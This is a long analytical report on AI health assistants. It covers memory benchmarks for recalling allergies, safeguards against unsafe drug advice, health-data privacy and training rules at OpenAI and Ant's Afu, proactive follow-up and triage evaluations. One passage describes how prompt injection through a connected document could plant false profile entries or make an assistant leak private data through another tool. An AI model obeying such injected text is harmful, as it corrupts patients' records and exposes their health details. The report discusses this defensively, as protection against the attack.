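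### Ant's test of medical memory

Ant Group has helped measure how often this happens. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 fictional patients with chronic diseases, based on de-identified data from Afu. Each patient has about 100 conversations with a simulated doctor over a year. Language models wrote the conversations, and 13 licensed physicians checked and corrected the material.

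Early in each history, the researchers planted "trap" facts that later answers must take into account, such as an allergy, a medicine to avoid or a tight budget. One patient with diabetes has a sulfonamide allergy, which becomes relevant when someone considers glimepiride, a diabetes tablet from a chemically related group. To answer well, the assistant must recall the allergy and assess whether it matters for glimepiride, since a sulfonamide allergy does not automatically rule out the whole group.

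The systems had to answer the test's 1,939 questions in batches after every ten conversations, using only what they had stored so far. In a second version, the researchers added about 200 extra conversations per patient as noise. Some were general health questions, such as how to avoid flu. Others were proxy questions about invented relatives with their own illnesses and medicines.

The table shows the six question types and the scores of Letta, one of the two best systems in the version without noise.

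| Question type | Questions | A correct answer must | Letta, no noise | Letta, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact | 400 | Name a medicine, value or other detail | 59.0% | 40.5% |
| Time | 374 | Date an event, or describe what happened on a date | 40.7% | 23.0% |
| Current state | 195 | Give the latest state or trace how it changed | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Multiple choice | 398 | Pick the options that suit this patient | 67.0% | 70.4% |
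| Personal advice | 381 | Respect the patient's own constraints | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| Chain of causes | 191 | Connect three to five entries | 19.2% | 14.0% |

Giving the model the raw conversations, without a memory system, produced the best average, 51.6%. Letta averaged 51.2%. When the history contained noise, the raw-conversation method fell to 38.8% and Letta fell to 41.6%, the best result with noise. Plain similarity search over the conversations fell only from 42.2% to 40.8%, so it did about as well as the most elaborate systems on noisy histories.

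Many of the errors would be hard for a user to spot. Depending on the system, 60% to 92% of wrong answers were confident and did not mention that information was missing. These shares are approximate because the researchers identified admissions of missing information by searching for phrases like "cannot be determined". An assistant that admits a gap can ask about allergies, but a user who receives a confident answer has no reason to mention one.

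For five of the patients, Wang and colleagues also picked out 87 questions where a wrong answer could be dangerous. Letta answered 60 (69%) correctly. In 8 of 12 cases it identified medicines the patient must avoid, and it responded properly to 12 of 17 emergencies.

### How far to trust these scores

The benchmark did not include Afu's own memory system, so the results do not show how often Afu forgets an allergy. It tested open-source memory systems on fictional patients, mostly with answers generated by GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. When the researchers used Qwen3-235B instead, Letta scored 49.2% without noise and 39.8% with it.

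For the four question types with longer answers, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was correct. In a sample of 60 personal-advice answers, it accepted only 58% of those that doctors considered correct. It often rejected sound advice because the answer did not mention the patient's history. The personal-advice scores are therefore probably too low.

The researchers also limited the model's input in the raw-conversation method to 128,000 tokens (pieces of words), while the benchmark's averages imply about a million per patient. The model could not have read most of a patient's year of conversations at once, and some of the method's losses with noise may have occurred because useful conversations no longer fit.

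A larger input limit would not prevent all errors. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) contains 100 patient histories, based on real hospital records and rewritten as conversations, that are short enough for GPT-5.1 to read in full. The model answered 88% of questions correctly when the evidence came from one hospital stay, but only 40% when it had to combine evidence from several stays. Models can also make errors within a single conversation. In *MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the best of 17 models scored just under 60% on medical conversations that averaged 22 rounds.

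### Why more memory can make answers worse

Memory saturation is the fall in accuracy as a system stores more entries, many of them similar or irrelevant. Wang and colleagues say they noticed it in Ant's real healthcare services before they built the test, but they give no figures.

Crowding explains part of the effect. Suppose the software retrieves five entries, and one entry about blood pressure is essential. If there are only four others like it, the software retrieves all five. After a year there may be 30 others, and if they all match the question equally well, the essential one has a 5 in 31 chance of being retrieved, or about 16%. Noise can also cause errors before retrieval, when a system that merges and deletes entries deletes one it should have kept.

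To test whether scores fell over time only because later questions were harder, Zhang and colleagues asked the same 105 early questions twice, once at the original point and once after the full history. The correct answers had not changed, but accuracy fell by 10 to 12 percentage points for Mem0, MemOS and similarity search.

Memory systems can also confuse old and new values of the same measurement. *MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight memory systems on the real hospital records of 91 patients, and outdated information was the most common type of error for seven of them. When asked for one patient's latest blood-clotting time, three systems answered 102.8 seconds, a result from earlier in the same hospital stay, instead of the latest value, 38.6 seconds.

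Chan and colleagues then added old laboratory values and irrelevant facts to the records. Accuracy with similarity search fell from 54% to 21%, while their own system, MedCache, stayed at 71%. MedCache records the period for which each fact is valid and removes expired facts before they reach the model. All the percentages are multiples of 1/24, so this part of the test was probably very small.

Researchers disagree about which step fails most. *EvalMem* (2026) tested seven general-purpose memory systems and traced errors to retrieval on about 26% of questions, to storage on about 10% and to answering on 5%. Wang and colleagues also found that retrieval was the most common cause, at about 40% of the failures they examined. Zhang and colleagues attribute about two thirds of failures to storage, but they include facts stored in a form that is hard to find, which others might count as retrieval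 failures. Either way, a developer who improves only retrieval will leave many errors uncorrected.

### Results from newer systems

Zhang and colleagues repeated the noisy version of Ant's test in November 2026 with ten of the patients. They used a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, to write the memory entries. The best existing system scored 41.4%, almost the same as the best score in May. GPT-5.1 still wrote the answers, so the result shows little about how much a newer model would help with answering.

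Their own system, MedGraph, scored 51.9%. It labels every fact with a date and the person it concerns, links successive doses or measurements, and excludes facts about relatives when it searches for facts about the patient. It also supplements every question with a short patient profile that lists every recorded allergy and drug warning, whether or not the profile seems relevant.

On 89 questions that depended on a particular safety fact, MedGraph failed to give the model that fact 1% of the time, compared with 38% to 81% for the five other systems. Yet it answered only 60.4% of a wider set of 180 safety questions correctly. Without the profile, MedGraph left out the fact on 49% of the 89 questions but still answered 56.0% of the wider set correctly. Always showing the model the fact therefore raised accuracy by only 4.4 percentage points, which suggests that the model often did not use it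 or made some other mistake.

*A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthJev, an agent that separates memory into five layers. Two shared layers hold safety rules and medical knowledge, and conversations with users cannot change them. The other three are private and hold the user's profile, including allergies; procedures that have worked for that user, such as a way of planning dinners; and a dated log of recent events.

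To test HealthJev, Li and colleagues used the hospital records of 20 real patients to create simulated users, who talked to the system every day for 90 days. An AI judge scored each day from 0 to 1 on recall, use of current values, accuracy, response to dangerous readings, privacy and overall helpfulness. HealthJev averaged 0.668. Three other memory systems scored 0.634, 0.593 and 0.502, so the weakest did no better than an agent with no memory, which scored 0.510.

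The combined score does not show how often HealthJev remembered an allergy. Only 1.8% of the users' 4,680 goals involved asking about a medicine, and the recall questions went back no more than 25 days. No humans checked the ratings. The study supports separating kinds of memory, but it provides little evidence about whether an assistant would remember an allergy that a user mentioned months earlier.

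### Keeping the allergy out of the search

A hard constraint is a fact, such as a severe allergy, that every answer must respect, regardless of what else the software retrieves. The safest approach is to keep these facts in a short record that the model receives with every question, so the assistant doesn't have to search for them. Letta already keeps some important information permanently visible, which may explain why its personal-advice score fell by only about 3 points with noise, while the raw-conversation method's score fell by 18.

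The South Korean company NAVER uses a similar approach in a health assistant that is already in service. Its memory system, described in *PIA* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), stores facts in fixed fields and supplies lasting ones, such as allergies and conditions, at every turn of the conversation. If someone asks about a drug or test that is not in the record, the system returns "no result" instead of the nearest match. Guan and colleagues' Healink also shares information among a patient's open conversations, so what the patient tells one department is available to another.

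The MedGraph results show that the model may give a dangerous answer even when its input includes the allergy. The assistant therefore needs a second safeguard that checks the finished answer before the user sees it. Ordinary code can look up the ingredients of each medicine in the question and the answer, compare them with the record, and block any recommendation that conflicts with it.

Both safeguards depend on the same record. Let *r* be the chance that an allergy is missing from it or wrong, *u* the chance that the model recommends the drug despite seeing the allergy, and *c* the chance that the final check misses the conflict. If the worst happens whenever the record is wrong, the chance of an unsafe recommendation is

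*r* + (1 − *r*) × *u* × *c*.

Suppose *r* is 2%, *u* is 10% and *c* is 1%, and that the model's errors and the check's errors are independent. The total is then about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the record. Beyond a certain point, a better model hardly helps, so the company should work on recording the allergy correctly.

Current memory systems can miss facts they should keep. In NAVER's own tests with synthetic users, its system never stored anything it should have ignored, but it missed 11% of what it should have kept. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler approach, asking a small model to pick out lasting facts from a conversation. An allergy could be recovered from the resulting store only 51% of the time.

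Zhu and colleagues studied assistants that run on a phone, where the model must discard much of its working record of a conversation to save space. In their test, users mentioned facts such as a drug allergy in passing among everyday requests. With the full record, the model recalled 97% of these facts. After it discarded 80% of the record, it recalled at most 1%. Earlier tests had produced much better results because they gave the software the final question before it selected what to discard, which is impossible in real use.

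In 99% of these failures, the model asked the user to repeat the information. That is much safer than the confident errors in Ant's test, but this finding comes from one small model tested on simple, templated conversations. These results are another reason to ask about allergies directly.

### Example: penicillin and a leftover antibiotic

In January, the 64-year-old woman with diabetes told her assistant that penicillin had once made her throat swell. In November, she has a sinus infection and asks whether she can take her husband's leftover Augmentin.

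If a user who is allergic to penicillin asks about treating a sinus infection, a memory system that relies on similarity might retrieve her blocked nose in spring, two headaches, a cold remedy and her husband's sinus infection, but not her allergy. The model might then reply that doctors often prescribe Augmentin for sinus infections. This is true, but taking Augmentin could kill her because it contains amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

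With an always-visible record, the model also receives this line: "Severe allergy: penicillin. Throat swelling. Reported by the user in January." The model should tell her not to take the Augmentin and to contact a clinic about the infection, mentioning her allergy. If she has already taken a tablet and has any swelling or trouble breathing, she needs an ambulance. If the model approves the Augmentin anyway, the code finds amoxicillin among its ingredients, matches it to the penicillin group and blocks the reply. The check also works if she asks only "What can I take?", because it examines the medicines in the answer.

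Suppose the January conversation was partly about her husband, and the software stored her allergy under his name. If her own record lists "none known", the model has no warning of the danger and the code finds no conflict. Sorting facts by person does not help, because it keeps the allergy out of her conversations. MedGraph rarely makes the opposite mistake. It wrongly assigned to the patient only 9 of 11,039 facts from conversations about other people.

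If the record contains only a vague entry such as "allergic to an antibiotic", the code has no ingredient to match. The assistant should then avoid approving any antibiotic and refer her to someone who can find out which one she is allergic to.

The record can also grow too long. After five years it might contain 40 lines, including a warning about a drug she no longer takes and an allergy that tests have ruled out. MedGraph never removes safety facts, so its profile would keep both. More text can make the model miss the line that matters. In Ant's test, LightMem improved when it retrieved 10 entries instead of 2, but got worse at 20.

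Code can check a 40-line record as reliably as a four-line one, but each outdated line may trigger a false warning. The record should therefore contain only facts that can make an answer unsafe. Her dislike of large tablets belongs in the ordinary profile, because little harm would result if a search missed it. A warning about a drug she has stopped taking can move there too, provided the software restores it if anyone suggests the drug again. Her penicillin allergy must stay in the record until a clinician rules it out, because deleting it by mistake would disable both safeguards.

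## What may the profile be used for, and who controls it?

An allergy record protects a user only if the assistant can read it whenever a medicine or food comes up, even in a chat about dinner or a holiday. Letting the assistant read health data almost everywhere can therefore make users safer, but keeping the data in one place better protects their privacy. OpenAI tried both arrangements in 2026, changing the rules of Health in ChatGPT three times between January and November.

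### From a hospital's record to an answer

A user opens the Health page in ChatGPT and picks a source, such as Apple Health, its Android counterpart Health Connect, or a hospital. To connect a hospital, the user searches for it by name, signs in with their patient account and agrees to share the records. Supported hospitals include those that use the Epic or Oracle Health record systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. When the feature launched in January, the records came through b.well, a company that gathers them from US healthcare providers.

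After a few minutes of syncing, the user reviews the conditions and medicines found, removes outdated entries and adds missing ones. OpenAI warns that connected information may be incomplete or old, and asks users to report changes and check important details against the original source. This makes users responsible for keeping the profile accurate. They know best which tablets they take, but may not know that a doctor only suspected a condition listed as a diagnosis.

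Users can also correct the profile by telling ChatGPT that they no longer take a medicine, and it confirms in the chat when it has saved the change. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* names three lists that users can edit this way: active conditions, current medicines and family history. It does not name allergies, although synced records may include them. An allergy list would be worth adding, because memory systems often lose allergies mentioned in passing. Correcting the profile does not change the hospital's record, so the user also has to tell the clinic, or the next doctor will see the old information.

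Once the data has synced, ChatGPT can use it in any conversation. In July it asked for permission first, and the user could allow one use or turn the prompts off by choosing "always allow". OpenAI reversed this default for new connections on 14 September, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Under the new default, ChatGPT uses the data whenever it is relevant and asks only before a sensitive action, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on it. Users can restore the prompts by choosing "always ask" in the settings.

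### Why OpenAI gave up the separate space

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the first version of ChatGPT Health kept health conversations, files and memories in a separate space, and none of this information could flow back into other chats. However, among people with access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside that space.

In those conversations, ChatGPT could not read files or memories in the health space. A user who had entered a penicillin allergy there and then asked about an antibiotic in an ordinary chat could have received an answer that ignored the allergy. For medication guidance, this risk is a strong argument for the change.

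Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, gave an example of the benefit from her own care. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reports that a hospital doctor prescribed her a standard antibiotic for an infection. ChatGPT, which had her medical history, warned that the drug could reactivate a serious infection from years before, and the doctor was relieved that she spoke up. This is one story, told by an executive at a product launch, but it shows how a stored fact can help when a doctor has only a few minutes per patient.

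The drawback is that health details can now turn up where the user doesn't expect them. Someone who asks for help with a job application while a colleague looks on may not want the reply to reflect their epilepsy. Asking permission each time would prevent this, but a user who taps "no" out of habit gets an answer that ignores their allergy. A better rule would depend on the purpose of the request. The assistant could read allergies and current medicines for any question about a drug or a meal, and use the rest of the profile only when the user asks about their health.

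OpenAI justified the September change by saying that more than 70% of Health users already let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. Some of them may have allowed this only because they were tired of the prompts, and new users who want to be asked each time now have to find the setting.

| | January 2026 | July | From 14 September | From 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected data | Health space only | Any conversation | Any conversation | Any conversation |
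| Does it ask before each use? | No | Yes, by default | Not for new connections, except for sensitive actions | As in September |
| Can chats that use the data train models? | No | No | No | Yes, depending on the user's setting |

### The promise about training

The last row of the table matters most for trust. In early November, OpenAI's help page still promised that the company would not train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that used them, whatever setting the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, limits that promise to the synced data. OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from it, to improve its models unless the user has turned off model improvement.

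In practice, connected data is hard to separate from conversations. If someone asks about a blood test and ChatGPT repeats the result, the result becomes part of the conversation. OpenAI does not say in the notice whether the change also covers conversations people had under the old promise. It also narrowed its wording on advertising. OpenAI used to rule out targeting ads with conversations that used connected data, but in both documents it now rules this out only for the data itself. Users have lost an explicit commitment, though this is not evidence that OpenAI plans such ads.

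Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, had warned of this in January. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), she points out that the company is bound only by its own promises and can change its terms at any time. Users may also still come across the older promises. b.well's *Connecting Your Health Records Into ChatGPT*, which uses the product's earlier name, tells patients that their data does not train AI models.

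OpenAI says the purpose of training on users' health conversations is to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. Real conversations probably would help, since people word their questions vaguely and omit details in ways that invented test questions don't capture. But the argument for reading a user's allergies by default doesn't apply to training, because reading them makes that user's next answer safer, while training mainly benefits OpenAI and later users. OpenAI could ask each person to opt in to training.

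### What stays after a user disconnects

The 30-day deletion that follows when a user disconnects a hospital or a watch covers the synced data but not the chat history.

If memory is on, ChatGPT's memories can hold another copy of information from a user's health records. If a user asks what an eGFR of 28 means, for example, a memory drawn from that chat could include the result, which is more sensitive than OpenAI's own example of a user who wants to sleep better because of an early work schedule. To remove a hospital's records from ChatGPT, a user therefore has to disconnect the hospital, delete the conversations that mention the records, and check the memories.

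A temporary chat creates no memories, but by default it also ignores existing memories and connected apps. A person who opens one to ask discreetly about a medicine therefore gets an answer that doesn't account for the other medicines they take. Since August, users have been able to choose a personalised temporary chat, which can read that information without adding to it. This is the better choice for a question about medicines, but the user has to select it before the conversation starts.

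Deleting a conversation may not protect it from a court. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reports that news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright obtained millions of ChatGPT logs, including temporary chats that OpenAI was supposed to delete after 30 days. Litigants and government agencies could seek health conversations in the same way, a particular worry for people in US states that restrict abortion or gender-affirming care. Sam Altman has called for a legal privilege to protect such conversations.

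### A pharmacy next to the answer

Ant Afu differs because it combines health advice with shopping and payment. City News Service reports that users can also claim costs back from commercial insurers in the app. Combining these services is convenient, especially for someone who is ill and far from a city, but it also means that the company giving the health advice can earn money from what the user does next.

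According to an essay on a BMJ blog, Afu shows affiliated businesses, such as Alibaba's pharmacy and Ant's insurance service, alongside public hospitals, with a similar appearance and no advertising labels. Users therefore can't tell whether Afu suggests a service because it suits the patient, because it is convenient, or because a partner benefits. The essay criticizes this opacity but does not accuse Ant of deceiving anyone.

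Companies in this market face considerable commercial pressure. Ant spent hundreds of millions of yuan advertising Afu in a single month in late 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Burn Cash to Try to Dominate AI Health Care* (2026). City News Service reports that companies expect to earn revenue later from hospitals, insurers and the medical spending that passes through their platforms. The same article quotes a commitment to keep basic health answers free and to design any future business model "with affordability in mind". Free answers can still steer users towards products they don't need.

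Other companies are in a similar position to Ant. Amazon runs an online pharmacy as well as a health assistant. Ping An Good Doctor belongs to an insurer and sells health plans to employers, who have their own reasons to want to know about an employee's illness.

A small bias towards selling would be hard to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of Afu's 20 million daily answers suggest buying something, and that commercial pressure raises this to 2.5%. That would add 100,000 suggestions a day, but nobody could tell from a single answer whether it was one of them. The company or an outside auditor could detect the bias by testing the assistant twice on the same cases, once with the shop connected and once without, and comparing how often it recommends a product. The assistant should also name the active ingredient before any brand, tell users when no medicine is needed, and label every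 service that earns money for the assistant's owner.

The profile needs to be kept more strictly separate from insurance. To pay a claim, an insurer needs the bill and the diagnosis for that visit, not five years of questions about chest pain, drinking and sleep. If users suspect that an insurer can see their profile, some will stop telling the assistant about symptoms that could raise their premium, and their profiles will lack information that is dangerous to miss.

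OpenAI intends connected records to be the user's own, and tells people who want to explore someone else's information to use a separate account or project. Afu's family records are useful to a daughter who manages her father's medication, but he may not know that she keeps one about him. If he can decide for himself, Ant should ask him directly for permission, let him see the record, and let him end his daughter's access.

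### What American law covers

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on the privacy of medical records, applies to hospitals, other healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data on their behalf. It does not normally cover a consumer app that a patient chooses to use. OpenAI says that Health in ChatGPT is not for use by organisations covered by HIPAA, and offers them separate products.

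Geoghegan said that sharing records with ChatGPT would remove their HIPAA protection, which is true of the copy in ChatGPT but not of the hospital's copy. OpenAI promises not to sell users' personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks such a promise. *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), a news article that EPIC reposted, therefore slightly overstates the risk when it says that no federal rule comparable to HIPAA would stop OpenAI from selling a diagnosis to an advertiser.

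The FTC also has a Health Breach Notification Rule for health apps outside HIPAA. It applies to electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and are mainly for the individual's own use, which seems to describe Health in ChatGPT. After a breach, the company must tell the FTC and, within 60 days, the people affected. Breaches include both theft by hackers and the company's own disclosure of data without the user's authorisation. In 2023 the drug-discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and others. However, the rule does little about uses that people have agreed to, and it gives users no right to have errors corrected.

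State laws fill part of the gap. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the information may count as consumer health data under laws in Washington and Nevada. Washington's law requires a separate signed authorisation before a company sells such data, and lets people have it deleted. HIPAA still helps with errors that began in a hospital, because patients can ask the hospital to amend its record so that the same mistake doesn't return with the next sync.

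### Europe and China

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) classes health information as special-category data, which a company may not process unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent to a stated purpose. Consent to the use of health data for personal answers does not cover advertising or model training. An opt-out setting like the one OpenAI now uses for training would probably not count as explicit consent. The definition of health data is also broad. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines counts as health data even when no prescription is needed, so a shop connected to an assistant holds sensitive data too.

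The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. A company must take reasonable steps to correct or erase wrong data without delay, and a user can demand a correction and normally expect a response within a month. If an assistant guesses that a woman is pregnant and stores the guess as a fact, she can have it corrected. The company must then tell everyone it shared the entry with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. To do so, it needs to know where each copy went, which is another reason to record the source and history of every entry.

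China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which governs Afu, treats health data and all data about children under 14 as sensitive personal information. A company may use such data only for a specific purpose and when sufficiently necessary. Where it relies on consent, it must ask for that consent separately from its general terms. Before passing personal information to another company, it must name the recipient, explain the purpose and get separate consent. A user's general agreement to use Afu would therefore not allow Ant to send their profile to an insurer. People can also ask for their data to be corrected or deleted, and can refuse marketing based on their personal characteristics.

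These rules are strong on paper, but much depends on when the company asks for consent. A patient who wants a hospital bill paid will agree to almost anything on the screen. The company should ask at another time to share the profile for any other purpose, and refusing should not delay the claim.

### False entries and leaks through connected tools

Legal rights don't help much if someone can manipulate the assistant. A language model receives both the user's request and any connected document as text, and does not always keep them apart. If a document contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it as though the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An injected instruction could add a false entry to the profile, such as a medicine the person doesn't take, or cause the assistant to send private details to an outsider through another connected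 tool.

Both risks grow as the profile connects to more software. Users can combine their health data with other apps in one conversation. In late November, OpenAI began adding Health to its "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, when the user may not be watching.

OpenAI reports two safeguards. Before ChatGPT takes an action in another app that could disclose health information, the software checks that the sharing matches the user's request, and for some sensitive actions it asks the user to confirm. OpenAI also has teams attack the system to look for weaknesses, but it gives no figures for how often the attacks succeed.

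These measures deal mainly with leaks. To guard against false entries, the assistant should treat anything it reads in a document as unconfirmed, like its own guesses. No document or connected tool should be able to remove an allergy or change a dose in the profile. ChatGPT shows a confirmation only after it has saved a change, so a user who doesn't read it could have a wrong medicine on the list for months. For high-risk medicines, the assistant should ask the user before making the change.

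## When should an assistant make contact first, and what must it do when it finds danger?

A health assistant should make contact first when the person has agreed to it and there is a specific reason, such as a reading that is due, a new medicine, a recent hospital stay or an unexpected silence. An unprompted message can catch a problem before the person thinks to ask about it. But if the assistant's profile of the person is wrong, the message can do more harm than an ordinary answer, because the person never asks a question that might expose the mistake.

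Afu's prompts about protein and sleep carry little risk, but the guidance Ant plans for older patients and people just out of hospital carries more because some of these users will report emergencies.

### The steps of follow-up

In each round of follow-up, the assistant chooses whom to contact and when, collects a symptom report or reading, checks that it is plausible and belongs to the right person, compares it with that person's own target, and responds. If it finds danger, it escalates by passing the case to a clinician or emergency service, or by telling the user to go to one. It then confirms that someone acted.

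Software that learns from past replies may contact the people who reply most, who are probably not the sickest. It should prioritize by risk instead, so that someone who has just left hospital or started insulin comes first. Reminders can also be wrong. If a woman's doctor has replaced lisinopril with losartan but her reminders still follow the old schedule, the assistant will tell her every morning to take a drug she has stopped, perhaps on top of the new one. The software should therefore build each reminder from the current profile just before sending it. It should also ask whether she has taken the tablet, because "take your tablet now" could lead someone who took it early to take a second one.

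The assistant should ask about specific symptoms. A person with heart failure who needs an extra pillow to breathe at night may answer "fine" to "How are you feeling?" and not think to mention the pillow unless asked. Each reading should include the time it was taken, since a watch or meter may upload yesterday's numbers today.

Suppose a user types 56 for blood sugar. In China, where meters show millimoles per litre, the user has probably dropped the decimal point from 5.6, a normal value. On an American meter, which shows milligrams per decilitre, 56 is low enough to need treatment. An assistant that discards the number as impossible could miss an emergency, so it has to ask the user to confirm the number and its unit. When a reading is far from the user's usual range, it should also ask whose it is, because couples often share a blood-pressure monitor.

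Each comparison needs three numbers: the target the clinician set, the person's usual value, and a fixed danger limit. A systolic pressure (the higher number in a blood-pressure reading) of 95 is normal for many young women but worrying in a man who takes three blood-pressure tablets and is usually at 150. Relying on the usual value alone can also miss a slow drift, as in Bowen Wan's taper, because no single step looks unusual.

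When an assistant finds danger, its response should begin with what to do now. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used symptom descriptions in Japanese, the model's main recommendation was repeatedly not urgent enough for the warning signs. A reviewer who judged only whether the answer was fluent and sounded concerned would easily miss this. Telling someone to ask their family or search online can delay care.

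An escalation sent at the weekend can fail because nobody reads the inbox until Monday. The assistant should identify who is on duty and send that person the patient's reading, medicines and symptoms, along with the advice it has already given. A delivery receipt shows only that the message arrived, so the case should stay open until a clinician records a decision or the patient reports having received care. If neither happens by a deadline, the assistant should contact someone else.

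A person who stops responding may have recovered, lost interest, gone into hospital or collapsed. An assistant that assumes they are well will overlook some of the people who most need help. One missed reading from someone with stable blood pressure calls for a reminder at most. If someone with heart failure misses a reading three days after leaving hospital, a member of staff should phone them the same day.

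### Example: low blood sugar before breakfast

A 64-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes lives alone and takes a tablet that can lower her blood sugar too much. At 7:10 she reports a reading of 2.8 millimoles per litre, about 50 milligrams per decilitre. Any reading below 3.0 millimoles per litre needs immediate treatment.

The assistant should tell her to take about 15 grams of fast-acting sugar, such as a small glass of ordinary fruit juice, to stay off the road, and to measure again in 15 minutes. If she is confused or can't swallow safely, she needs an ambulance and should not try to drink.

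At 7:25 she hasn't replied, so the assistant sends another message and places an automated call. A few minutes later, a staff member phones the neighbour she named as her emergency contact. If the neighbour doesn't answer, the staff member gives the ambulance service the patient's address. Clinicians should set the exact times, and the patient must have agreed to all of this in advance.

Suppose instead that she reports 5.1 at 7:30. She is safe for now, but tablets like hers can act for a day or longer, so her sugar may fall again. She should eat, keep measuring, and ask the clinic what to do before she takes her next tablet. The clinic also has to find out why her sugar fell. She may have skipped dinner, or her kidneys may be clearing the drug more slowly than before.

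### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose that 10 million people each send one blood-pressure reading a day and that 1 in 1,000 is in danger. Suppose also that a detector has 95% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 95% of those in danger) and 99% specificity (it raises no alarm for 99% of the others).

Of the 10,000 people in danger, the detector finds 9,500 and misses 500. Of the 9,990,000 others, it raises an alarm for 1%, or 99,900. If *p* is the share of people in danger, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alarms that are real is

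*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)),

which here is 9,500 / 109,400, or 8.7%. A person who is never in danger would still get between three and four false alarms a year, enough to teach many people to ignore them.

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to ask for a second reading. The table assumes that the assistant drops the alarm unless the second reading also triggers it, and that the detector again catches 95% of the people in danger.

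| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 9,500 | 99,900 | 500 | 8.7% |
| Two readings, unrelated errors | 9,025 | 999 | 975 | 90% |
| Two readings, half the false alarms recur | 9,025 | 49,950 | 975 | 15% |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it because a cuff that is too small for the arm gives a high reading both times, and anxiety about the first result keeps the second one high. The second reading also nearly doubles the number of missed cases, so it should never delay help for someone with symptoms.

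Matching the response to the urgency solves part of this problem. When a blood pressure reading is above 180/120, the assistant should ask at once about chest pain, breathlessness, weakness or numbness, and trouble seeing or speaking. Anyone with these symptoms needs an ambulance without a second measurement. Anyone without them can rest for a few minutes, measure again, and contact a clinician that day if the result is still very high. A week of systolic readings around 165 calls for an appointment. Ten false alarms for every real one may be acceptable if each requires the user to sit for five minutes, but not if each sends an ambulance.

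Clinics could not handle the alarms from single readings. If each doctor handled 50 cases a shift, roughly the load of the doctors whom Guan and colleagues compared with Healink, 109,400 alarms a day would occupy almost 2,200 doctors, about 2,000 of them on false alarms. Afu receives 16% of its consultations in the small hours. If the same share of alarms arrived then, 17,500 people a night would need someone awake to respond. A company therefore has to arrange the staff before it decides how many people to monitor. Raising the alarm threshold to suit a small team would reduce the workload, but the assistant would miss more people in danger.

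The calculation also leaves out everyone who doesn't send a reading. If another million people were due to send one and didn't, and the same proportion were in danger, that would be 1,000 people, twice as many as the detector misses. The true number could be higher, because very ill people are less able to take a reading.

### How well do chatbots judge urgency?

When someone reports a symptom instead of a number, the language model has to triage, or decide how urgently the person needs care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the condition requires. Many people already use chatbots for triage. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician.

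In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of ChatGPT Health in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai, the New York institution where they work, described it as the first independent safety evaluation of the product in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine, and three physicians independently rated each one's urgency on a four-level scale from home care to the emergency department. The researchers ran every case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and gender and whether someone played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers.

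AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* summarises a study in which ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency but underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated that of 65% of non-urgent cases. According to Mount Sinai, it recognised textbook emergencies. Its failures included advising patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. OpenAI told the British medical magazine Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that it continually updates the model.

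Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the 52% to only four case descriptions, one with test results and one without for each of two conditions, an asthma attack and ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health answered sixteen versions of each description and rated the urgency too low in 33 of the 64 answers, 28 of 32 for asthma and 5 of 32 for ketoacidosis. A physician who reviewed the retest did not agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department immediately.

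They also criticize the format Ramaswamy and colleagues used, which made ChatGPT Health choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. The table shows under-triage on the four emergency descriptions.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
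|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, as in the first study | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | One letter | 20.8% |

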